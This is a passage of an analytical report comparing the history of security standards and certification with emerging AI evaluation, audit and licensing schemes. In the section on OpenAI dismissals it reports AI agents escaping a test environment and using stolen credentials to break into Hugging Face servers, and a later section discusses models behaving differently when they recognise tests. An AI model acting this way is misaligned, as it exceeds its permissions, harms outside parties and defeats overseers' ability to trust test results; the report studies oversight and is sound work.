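Epoch ran that test in April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, and o3 scored about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had allowed its version far more computing time, and Epoch used a later edition of the problem set. But someone who bought the public model because of the December score got a weaker model, as people did when Meta advertised one version of Llama 4 and released another.

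Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to about 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others, it has probably trained on them. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the check would miss a five-point gain from stray training data. Its score on 50 problems would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and the gap between the two groups would have to exceed roughly 13 points to rule out luck.

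Hard problems are expensive to write, and a developer is an obvious source of the money. Keeping the arrangement secret did more damage than the payment. In November 2024, readers and some of the people who wrote the answers had no way to know that the benchmark's largest customer also held most of those answers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

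On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They replied a week later in an open letter, which went to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the researchers had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation.

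*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), published by the Associated Press, gives the fullest account of both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter says that Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

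Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher may break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company asked for, particularly if nobody has defined what an invited investigator may learn. The researchers also claim that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, which could be true whoever was right about the messages. An evaluator who investigates an incident relies on employees to explain what the logs mean and which other logs exist. Employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders have reason to answer narrowly and to check with a lawyer first.

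Better contracts between developers and evaluators could prevent some of this. They could state what staff may disclose and commit the developer not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. The researchers made a broader request, asking OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company.

### An auditor by 31 December

Two days before the *Journal*'s report, the White House had announced an accord under which companies would hire outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess them, and form a board committee to consider the findings. President Trump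 called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI and is the president's preferred term for it. The first deadlines followed in December, and The Next Web's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

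The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check, and they write those standards themselves. A Common Criteria vendor could also choose its own claims but had to state them in a security target that a government agency reviewed.

Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its largest risks out of the scope. Desai sells accredited assessments and would gain from a rule that required them, but the gap is real, and the Common Criteria record shows how vendors can exploit such gaps. Desai also mentions a new product from the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC. It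 combines an examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Retesting this often would address some of the drift that leaves a Common Criteria certificate out of date.

### What NIST writes, and for whom

According to NIST (2025), its US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the president ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though some agencies still write "AI" and older documents keep the old name.

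Its duties are in tension. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* says that the centre will make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. It will also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The last two duties give it a reason to soften its public criticism of American models. The NSA's double role in cryptography was more dangerous because the agency could exploit a hidden weakness, but foreign standards bodies may view CAISSI's proposals with some of the same suspicion.

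NIST publishes its guidance in draft and invites comments from anyone. Three recent drafts cover evaluation:

| Draft | Subject | Comments open until |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | 31 March 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | A four-stage method, the "TEVV-Athlon", for building a test to suit one organisation | 6 October 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do | 22 February 2027 |

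The first and most basic draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for making AI tests valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Unlike a common benchmark such as AILuminate, the second draft helps organisations design their own assessments, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. Two organisations that follow it faithfully may therefore produce results that cannot be compared.

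The uplift draft is the most directly relevant to dangerous abilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment on 24 November 2026. Companies that run uplift trials now decide for themselves how large a difference counts as serious. A shared method would make two companies' figures comparable, but the companies could still draw different conclusions from them because the document is voluntary.

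NIST's uplift draft is open for comment for 90 days. An IETF last call lasts at least two weeks, and the first version of AILuminate had no public comment period. But NIST only has to consider the comments and may then publish what it likes, while an IETF chair has to find rough consensus. If NIST published the comments with its answers, outsiders could check whether it had dealt with the important objections, which it failed to do with Dual EC.

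NIST also runs tests. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation platform provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Test data that developers have never seen is harder to train on than a public benchmark, and a government agency doesn't need to sell early access to cover its costs, as FrontierMath's makers in effect did. A NIST consortium has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and the NIST news page lists a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, a subject that the Hugging Face break-in made urgent.

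Other governments have institutes like CAISSI. In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States, formed an international network of these institutes. Some have since tested the same models together to see how far their results agree and to develop common practices. This kind of agreement is easier to reach than a treaty because the members only have to agree on method. It may become harder if the American member has instructions to resist foreign rules and secure American dominance in standards.

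The centre's independence at home is also in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A president negotiating with AI companies may have a legitimate interest in learning early what the tests show, but he may also want the results to suit the negotiation. The centre's independence matters more because one proposal in Congress would make its director the licensing authority for every frontier auditor in the country.

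### Who should license the auditors

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a developer lacks. It also warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter. CDT's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), adds that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public.

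That worry dates back to the idea's origin. Axios' *Independent AI safety panels* (2025) described a plan by the non-profit Fathom for panels of outside testers, in which companies that met a panel's standards would get some legal immunity. Supporters saw immunity as the incentive for companies to join. But if a panel's standards were weak, people harmed by an AI system could lose a lawsuit because the company had passed an easy test.

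#### The states

Three states passed laws in 2026, which Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises.

- Illinois, in SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access, for keeping records and for publishing results.
- California passed two laws. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits.
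- Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

Illinois has made audits compulsory, although no one has finished writing standards for them. California has started writing standards but has no comparable audit requirement. It is not yet clear whether there are enough auditors for either state. California's governor also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether evaluators should work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Evaluators inside a company would depend less on the willingness of staff to talk to them, but they may become reluctant to embarrass colleagues they have worked with for a year. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

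#### Congress

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The lobbying firm ML Strategies notes that for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could include Illinois's audit requirement. Section 112 would have the director of the NIST centre license and oversee the verification organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Another section would forbid developers to retaliate against whistleblowers. It is unclear whether that would have helped Korbak, since answering an invited evaluator's questions isn't obviously whistleblowing.

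IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the bill would require large developers to be audited twice a year and would shield the auditors from liability. The shield would encourage firms to enter a new and risky business, but for AI auditors it would also weaken one of the pressures that keep accountants careful. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that a bad audit can destroy an auditor. A broad enough shield would make that less likely in AI.

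One definition in the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026) excludes making a model available to a third party mainly for evaluation, presumably so that a developer can give evaluators early access without triggering the duties that come with a release. The VET AI Act, a lighter bill in the U.S. Senate, would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines for outside assurance, which the bill defines as independent and impartial evaluation.

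The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. According to Fortune (2026), the president cancelled a signing event in May for an order on frontier models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China, and later signed a version that relies on the companies' cooperation.

#### Stopping a release

An audit matters less if nobody can act on its findings. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three positions on this. The House draft would let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. Anthropic's policy framework went furthest and would let the government block or deter a model that outside assessors find too dangerous. Fathom, which has promoted verification organisations from the start, also insists that auditors must test the models with their own tools, not just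 confirm that a company follows its own procedures. The accord's auditors, by contrast, are meant to assess a company's controls.

The House draft would also license the organisations that do this testing, but there is a reasonable argument against licences while few people can do the work and the methods change every few months. A qualifying test written in 2026 might exclude someone who invents a better method in 2027. The Common Criteria record also shows that a licence achieves little if the government never withdraws one. But without a licence or some other check on entry, the developer alone decides who counts as an evaluator, which is the gap Desai found in the accord.

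#### Taking the choice away from the developer

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would still pay for audits but would no longer choose the auditor. They write that safety claims now rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. This leaves out METR and the government institutes, which aren't vendors, but it describes the commercial market well.

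Having a clearinghouse assign auditors would change the incentives more than licensing does. In the invented firewall example, the lenient laboratory won ten extra customers a year because vendors sought it out. If a clearinghouse assigned the work, leniency would bring in no customers, and the government wouldn't have to catch and punish the laboratory to make strictness profitable. The clearinghouse could also compare auditors, because it would see many audits of similar models.

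Garcia and Siegel Singh argue in the memo that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and they propose the clearinghouse partly in response. Yet the clearinghouse would itself operate under direct government oversight, and CAISI's experience suggests that a White House can quickly take an interest in an office that tests AI. A private body could avoid that problem, but if the companies set it up and funded it, as they plan to do with their Standards Authority, they would again control the choice.

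The clearinghouse would also depend on developers choosing to take part, because the fee is opt-in and access to a closed model still needs the developer's consent. A developer that disliked the auditor it was sent could stop paying and go back to hiring its own.

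## What the cases share and what they predict for AI evaluation

The table compares ten cases from the older bodies. The payment column covers the people who wrote the text or did the testing, not the organisation's own budget.

| Case | Who took part | Who decided, and how | Who paid the people doing the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec (IETF, 1998) | Open to all; mostly vendors' engineers | Chairs, by rough consensus | Mostly employers | Too many options; the repair took seven years |
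| TLS 1.3 (IETF, 2018) | Open to all; vendors' engineers and academic analysts | Chairs, by rough consensus | Employers and research grants | Analysts found a serious attack in a draft; about 70% of popular websites supported it by 2024 |
| Standalone ML-KEM (IETF, 2026) | Open to all, including security agencies and their suppliers | Chairs, by rough consensus | Mostly employers | Approved after three last calls; no known flaw, but too new to judge |
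| Do Not Track (W3C, 2019) | Members and invited experts | Consensus, with votes as a last resort | Employers; most advocates gave their own time | Few websites obeyed the signal |
| Encrypted Media Extensions (W3C, 2017) | Members | The Director; 58% of voting members upheld the decision | Mostly employers | Safer than plug-ins, but researchers got no legal protection |
| Dual EC (ISO, 2005; NIST, 2006) | National bodies at ISO; paying members at X9 | National ballots at ISO; NIST's own staff | Governments and vendors | Very probable back door; NIST kept it for nearly eight years |
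| Simon and Speck (ISO, 2018) | National bodies, some with academic cryptographers | Ballots, plus a judgement on sustained opposition | Mostly employers; the NSA paid the designers | SC 27 rejected them; no practical attack known |
| Office Open XML (ISO, 2008) | National bodies, some with late joiners | Ballots with two thresholds | Mostly employers | Approved at the second ballot; no security outcome |
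| Orange Book (1983) | Government evaluators and American vendors | The NSA's evaluators | Taxpayers; vendors wrote the documents | 76 evaluations in fifteen years |
| Common Criteria (1996) | Governments, vendors and licensed laboratories | Government schemes, from the laboratories' reports | Vendors, who also choose the laboratory | Thousands of certificates; serious flaws in some certified chips |

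### What each factor explains

The best evidence in the table comes from two pairs of cases, each handled by a single body. The IETF produced IPsec and TLS 1.3 under nearly the same rules, and SC 27 handled both Dual EC and Simon and Speck. In the later case of each pair, skilled cryptographers with a reason to find faults examined the proposal before it could be approved. Better tools and distrust of the NSA also played a part, so the cryptographers' involvement probably doesn't fully explain the different outcomes.

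*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites an estimate that a medium or large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins, even if it only uses the technology. Companies that would simply benefit from a good standard can leave the work to others, so firms that favour a particular solution tend to be over-represented. People whom an AI model might harm have even less reason to pay to take part than its corporate customers do.

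The decision rule matters most when a group can't agree. Consensus then favours whoever can accept a deadlock, regardless of which design is better. Deadlock suited the advertisers in Do Not Track, the opponents of the banks' proposal and the critics of Simon and Speck.

Employers paid for most of the work on both successful and failed protocols, so funding can't explain much of the difference between them. Funding matters more in testing, but under the Common Criteria vendors began both to pay the testers and to choose them, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. In none of the ten cases did a vendor pay a tester that someone else chose, so the cases offer no precedent for the proposed American clearinghouse, which would assign auditors to developers.

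### Commercial conflict and delay at the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examines a narrower question, whether commercial interests slow agreement, using a much larger sample. Simcoe collected all 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that had at least one revision. They came from 249 groups, and the IPsec group had the most, with 123.

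The period suits the question because the internet was becoming commercial. People from private companies made up about half of IETF participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. For each draft, Simcoe calculated the share of organisations on the group's mailing list that had .com or .net addresses during the year before the draft appeared. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Groups with many companies might also be slow because their subjects are harder. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents the IETF publishes without endorsing them. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a difficult subject delays both. But only a standard gives a company's technology the IETF's endorsement, so only a standard should be worth a long dispute. If commercial participation delays standards but not the other documents, conflict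 is the likely cause.

The average standard took 774 days, and the average unendorsed document took 595. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation widened this gap by 7.8 days. Participation grew by about 30 points over the decade, which implies that a typical standard took 234 days longer (30 × 7.8), or nearly eight months.

The estimate varies with the method but stays positive. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, he got 5.4 days per point. Authors might also move a controversial draft to the unendorsed track to avoid a fight, so he corrected for this by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in each first draft, which show that its authors meant to write a standard. The estimate rose to 12.3 days, with a much wider margin of error. The effect was strongest in areas where the technology was changing fast, such as internet applications,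 and close to zero in some settled areas.

Standards written by authors from universities and non-profits took about five months longer, relative to those authors' unendorsed documents, than standards written by others. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, because they can't license a patent in return for support or help a rival on another committee. This finding is less secure, because the difference shrank to three months in the comparison within working groups, where it could have been due to chance. If it holds, evaluators from universities and non-profits may struggle to get even good methods adopted in committees full of AI developers.

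Simcoe's method assumes that nobody fights over unendorsed documents, but the TLS group fought over one, the ML-KEM draft, through three last calls. Such fights would slow the documents he used for comparison and make his estimate too low. He also didn't measure whether the delays did any good. An earlier version of the study found that slower standards received more citations, but an important standard may attract both more argument and more citations.

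### Waiting for the other side to give way

Farrell and Simcoe explain the delays with a model in which two companies each propose a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. They can't pay each other or merge the designs, so the argument ends only when one gives way. Economists call this a war of attrition. Both companies gain from any agreed standard, and gain more from a better one, but the company whose proposal wins gains more than the other. A company with a stronger proposal has more to gain by winning, so it holds out longer, and the committee ends up with the better standard after a delay.

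Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, that the two proposals score 6 and 8, and that the winner gains 1.5 times as much as the loser. If the company with the 6 knew its rival's score, it would give way at once only if that score were above 6 × 1.5 = 9. It doesn't know, so each week it weighs the value it would lose through more delay against the chance that the rival will give up. In the model, the company gives way, and the better proposal wins, when delay has reduced the value of a standard to (1 − 6²/10²)^(1.5 − 1) = 0.64^0.5 = 80% of its starting value.

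| Winner's gain compared with the loser's | Value left after the wait | Quality of 8, less the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 96% | 7.7 |
| 1.5 times | 80% | 6.4 |
| 3 times | 41% | 3.3 |

Tossing a coin at the start would give an average quality of 7 with no delay, so in this example waiting is worthwhile only when the winner gains little more than the loser. If the proposals scored 3 and 9, waiting would be worthwhile in all three rows, because the company whose proposal scored 3 would give way early.

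Farrell and Simcoe suggest letting a neutral participant break the deadlock, even one who doesn't know which proposal is better. The weakest proposals drop out early, while delay still does little harm. If both sides are still holding out after that, both proposals are probably good and it matters less which one wins. The neutral participant could be a member without a stake, a large customer, or a government that will choose for itself after a deadline. The European Commission could play this part for AI standards by using its power to write common specifications.

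The model assumes that both companies prefer either standard to none, which fits two firms with rival file formats. It doesn't fit Do Not Track, where the advertisers were better off without a standard and lost nothing by delaying. An AI developer whose system might fail a test is in the same position as the advertisers. A deadline will hurry such a developer only if missing it leads to something the developer likes less than the standard. The EU's first deadline for the high-risk duties would have had that effect, but the legislature moved it.

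### Five predictions

#### Lenient evaluators will win business

Where developers choose their own auditors, the auditors who find fewer problems will get more work, because leniency saves the developer repairs and delay. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled a similar choice among standards bodies. In Simcoe's summary, a company picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade its customers. Customers therefore limit leniency when they know which approvals to distrust. Few buyers of AI services will be able to tell one new auditor from another, so they will do little to limit it.

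The evidence for this prediction is anecdotal and weaker than the reasoning behind it. It consists of the tachograph case and critics' accounts of vendors moving to easier Common Criteria laboratories. The best counterexample is METR, which OpenAI invited to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and which published a detailed report. But METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and investigating a public embarrassment is different from a routine audit that few people will read.

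#### Paperwork will come before pass marks

Standards bodies will probably agree on management procedures long before they agree on how safe a model has to be, because every company on a committee can write a risk policy, but some companies' products might not meet a pass mark. The EU's first finished AI standard covers quality management, and the Frontier Model Forum requires its members to have safety processes but doesn't specify what results would be too dangerous. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) connects NIST's habit of publishing frameworks without concrete metrics to the failure of earlier federal standards for software.

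AILuminate's numerical grades are a partial exception, but most of them only compare a chatbot with small open models.

Immature science would produce the same order of events as conflict between companies, since nobody can set a sensible pass mark for something they can't measure. But if measurement is what delays pass marks, the first ones will cover whatever testers measure best, even if a large developer fails. If the delay comes from conflict, they will cover subjects on which every large developer already passes.

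#### Agreement will slow as the stakes grow

Simcoe's results suggest that committees will take longer once a standard determines who can sell a model. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for its contractors followed this pattern. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, industry pushback narrowed the scheme and slowed its introduction for years.

Office Open XML is a strong counterexample. Microsoft had a lot at stake, but ISO approved the format 15 months after Ecma submitted it. Simcoe expects a quick result when one side has far more resources or a far stronger interest than the others. TLS 1.3 also moved fairly fast for its size, because browser makers and large websites wanted it. The prediction should therefore hold for committees where rivals of similar strength want different tests, such as ISO's subcommittee on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could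 agree quickly in their planned Standards Authority, because all three would benefit from rules they can all meet.

#### Drafts that outsiders attack will have fewer flaws

A fault in a draft test can be fixed by editing a few lines, but once the test is finished, the same fault can invalidate every score that people have published with it. TLS 1.3 is the main supporting case, and WPA3, which a closed consortium wrote in the same period, is the contrast. Dual EC shows that inviting comments helps only if somebody has to answer them. Outside researchers showed in 2006 that its output wasn't properly random, and NIST published it without fixing the flaw.

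Publishing the questions in an AI evaluation would let developers train on them, a problem that protocols don't have. A body can still publish the rest of the method, including the scoring rule, the number of attempts per question and the grader's error rate. MLCommons has reasons to keep its grader secret too, but outsiders then can't check how much the grader's mistakes distort the grades. The prediction rests largely on one case that went well, and better analytical tools account for part of that success.

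#### Certificates will go out of date

This is the safest of the five predictions, because it requires only that models change faster than auditors can test them, not that anyone behave badly. If a developer releases a new version every two months and an auditor tests one version a year, customers spend at least ten months of the year using versions that nobody has audited. Something similar has already happened at the launches of o3 and Llama 4, where the version tested differed from the version released.

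Testing an AI system before release can reveal a dangerous ability in time to stop the release, but passing is weak evidence about later versions or new uses. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) is right about this limit but overstates the case against testing when it argues that schemes like the EU's AI Act wrongly assume that testing before release can settle how risky a system is. A certificate can also come with continuing duties, as in the EU's cybersecurity scheme, which requires certificate holders to monitor their products for new flaws. These duties are recent, and nobody has yet measured their effect.

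#### Signs to watch for

| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient evaluators win business | Developers drop auditors who publish serious criticism | A developer rehires an auditor whose findings delayed a release |
| Paperwork before pass marks | The Standards Authority's first documents cover incident reports and accreditation, with no minimum result | An EU or ISO standard sets a minimum result that a large developer's current model fails |
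| Slower agreement | ISO's AI requirements take longer than its purely informative AI reports, and the gap grows | The gap stays the same as more companies join |
| Fewer flaws after open analysis | Outsiders find a fault in NIST's uplift draft by 22 February 2027, and the final text repairs it | Outsiders later find serious faults in the final text that were already in the draft |
| Certificates go out of date | Audit reports describe versions that the developer has already replaced | Laws or contracts require a new test after every major update, and developers comply |

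The test for slower agreement copies Simcoe's design, because a late standard on its own could be the result of difficult science.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the cases concern protocols, and a company that departs from a protocol hurts itself because its products may not work with others. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways for products to become compatible: adopters can converge without a committee, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leading company, or use converters. All four work because users want products that fit together. A chatbot, however, still works if its developer uses an unusual safety test. A developer may even prefer a test that no competitor uses, because then nobody can compare the results.

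AI evaluation standards resemble Do Not Track and Dual EC more than TLS 1.3, because companies could ignore those two without breaking anything. No law required companies to honor the Do Not Track signal, and it had little effect, while government validation helped get Dual EC into products. AI evaluation standards will probably spread as Dual EC did, through laws and purchasing rules, so the choices of legislators and large buyers will matter more than they did for TLS.

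Simcoe notes that he could study delay without worrying about compliance because compatibility standards are self-enforcing. With certification schemes and codes of conduct, he writes, the problems may instead be poor compliance, a search for the friendliest body, or competing standards. His estimate of delay may therefore be less applicable to AI evaluation than the evidence about vendors and laboratories.

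#### A product that recognises the test

Firewall evaluators could assume that a firewall would behave the same in the laboratory as in an office. Car regulators learned not to assume this in 2015, when the US government revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had noticed the difference from the test results by measuring exhaust on the road.

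Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A language model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, if test prompts look different from those of ordinary users. An auditor who followed a perfect standard would then get a reliable result for audits, but it might not hold in ordinary use. The Common Criteria record does not show how to deal with this, although monitoring models in ordinary use would be the equivalent of measuring a car's exhaust on the road.

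AI testers also disagree about what a result means, even when they trust it. A cryptographer who breaks a cipher can settle the argument by showing the recovered message. If a model gives a novice some help with a pathogen, testers still have to argue about whether the help would matter in a real laboratory.

#### Who can get at the model

The researchers who found the ROCA flaw studied keys from cards in their possession, and the analysts of TLS 1.3 needed only a public draft. Outsiders can study open-weight AI models in much the same way, but they need the developer's consent to study most of the strongest models.

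Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Most of the researchers capable of evaluating the leading systems work for the companies that build them. The Committee for Justice, an advocacy group that opposes requiring government approval for release, notes that even the outside investigation at OpenAI had only six days on site and about $400,000 in donated computing credits, and produced preliminary answers. Cryptography also had few experts in the 1990s, but universities employed many of them, and they could break a protocol without asking its designers for permission.

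#### Ten famous cases

The ten cases are a small sample, and most are well known because something went wrong or people quarrelled. The IETF alone published 208 RFCs in 2025, and outsiders heard of disputes over very few of them. The cases can therefore show how a process fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Only Simcoe's study of drafts and the Brno researchers' study of certificates cover thousands of items, and neither measures whether a body's rules affected the number of flaws.

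The five predictions also fit the cases partly because the cases suggested them. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of security standards from each body, record who took part and how the body decided, and only then look up each standard's flaws.

### Earlier attempts to learn from other fields

The study closest to this subject is *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* by Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA. It goes back to the 1960s, when several people began to share one computer and the military worried about its secrets. Many experts believed the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker calls this approach "at best a partial success" and blames its failures largely on politics and policy, which he expects to affect AI standards too. The record of the Orange Book and the Common Criteria supports his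 view.

Microsoft, which commissioned the study, sells AI products and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. According to its overview of the project, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), its Office of Responsible AI gathered experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The overview contrasts strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance but is slow and expensive, with the more adaptive methods of cybersecurity and bank stress tests, where a test may serve mainly to reveal risks. A company that faces regulation has an interest in the adaptive methods. Still, Microsoft published a study that harshly judged the record of one of these adaptive fields, which is some evidence that it didn't dictate the findings.

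The experts in Microsoft's project agreed that early design choices are hard to undo. Thirty years after the Common Criteria scheme began, vendors still choose their own laboratories. The companies signing the first contracts with AI auditors this month may be setting a pattern that is just as hard to change.

Stewart Gloster takes a more favourable view of the same history in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*. She argues that cybersecurity "found its footing" by writing good practice into adaptable standards, and that AI policy can do the same. She and Baker may be judging different things, since standards for managing security have spread widely and changed with the threats, while the certification of individual products has done less well.

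*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws lessons from case studies in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. According to one of them, a new American workplace safety rule takes 10 to 12 years, which would cover many generations of AI models. The report recommends retesting AI systems as they change, making certifiers consistent with one another, and building test facilities to check whether the standards work. The last recommendation would fill the gap that GAO found in the Common Criteria. The report relies on presentations and discussion, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that any of them succeeded.

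RAND studied the enforcement of security rules. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their subject is how developers protect their models and systems, including from theft, and not how anyone tests a model's behaviour. They conclude that a scheme needs four things:

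- a capable organisation in charge
- clear requirements
- a way to verify compliance
- a way to enforce it

Schemes that were weak in any of these had gaps more often. The Common Criteria had the first three in some form but made little visible use of the fourth.

Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, and lowest for limiting costs to industry. They expect an industry-run certification scheme to benefit from companies' technical knowledge but to set more lenient requirements, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. Both expectations fit the planned Standards Authority. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. RAND funded the work with gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on AI risk. RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings.

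### The authority of the word "standard"

All these attempts assume that AI evaluations can develop as other standards did. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to this comparison in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They argue that in other industries, people first agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. In AI, the tests came first, and companies and officials talk about them as if they were the agreed standard. A company that publishes a safety test for its own model then appears to be an authority on safety, although nobody outside the company accepted the test.

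Abdu and Jacobs trace this through public statements. OpenAI, for example, has described itself as leading the way in safety and cited its own evaluations on subjects such as child protection, bias and elections. Abdu and Jacobs point out that these subjects involve political and moral choices that skill in building AI models doesn't qualify anyone to make. A company can also choose the tests that suit it, because many exist and there is little agreement on which is appropriate.

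They also discuss testimony to the US Senate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared AI with aircraft and cars and said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". In their view, the comparison makes testing look like the natural way to govern AI, and his remark then becomes a reason to delay regulation and fund technical research. Anthropic does gain from delay, but Amodei's description was accurate, and the EU's experience suggests that a legal deadline can't produce a test that nobody knows how to write.

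Their objection applies more to the Frontier Model Forum, which only developers can join, than to AILuminate, whose working group is open to anyone. It hardly applies to ISO's planned specification for assessing chatbots, because the national bodies on the committee will vote on it.

However, Abdu and Jacobs rely heavily on the legitimacy of traditional standards, and the older record shows that formal procedure can also lend unearned authority. Dual EC went through committees, ballots and public comment, and both ISO and NIST endorsed it. Their endorsement made it dangerous, since few buyers would otherwise have accepted such a slow algorithm. Abdu and Jacobs partly accept this, as they don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem by itself. They want governments to make sure that agreement on goals comes before tests, and that the public interest is represented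 in setting both.

#### Why companies should still take part

Keeping developers out of the committees would remove most of the people who know how the models work. It could also discourage the kind of help Mozilla gave to TLS 1.3. Mitch and colleagues add that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them.

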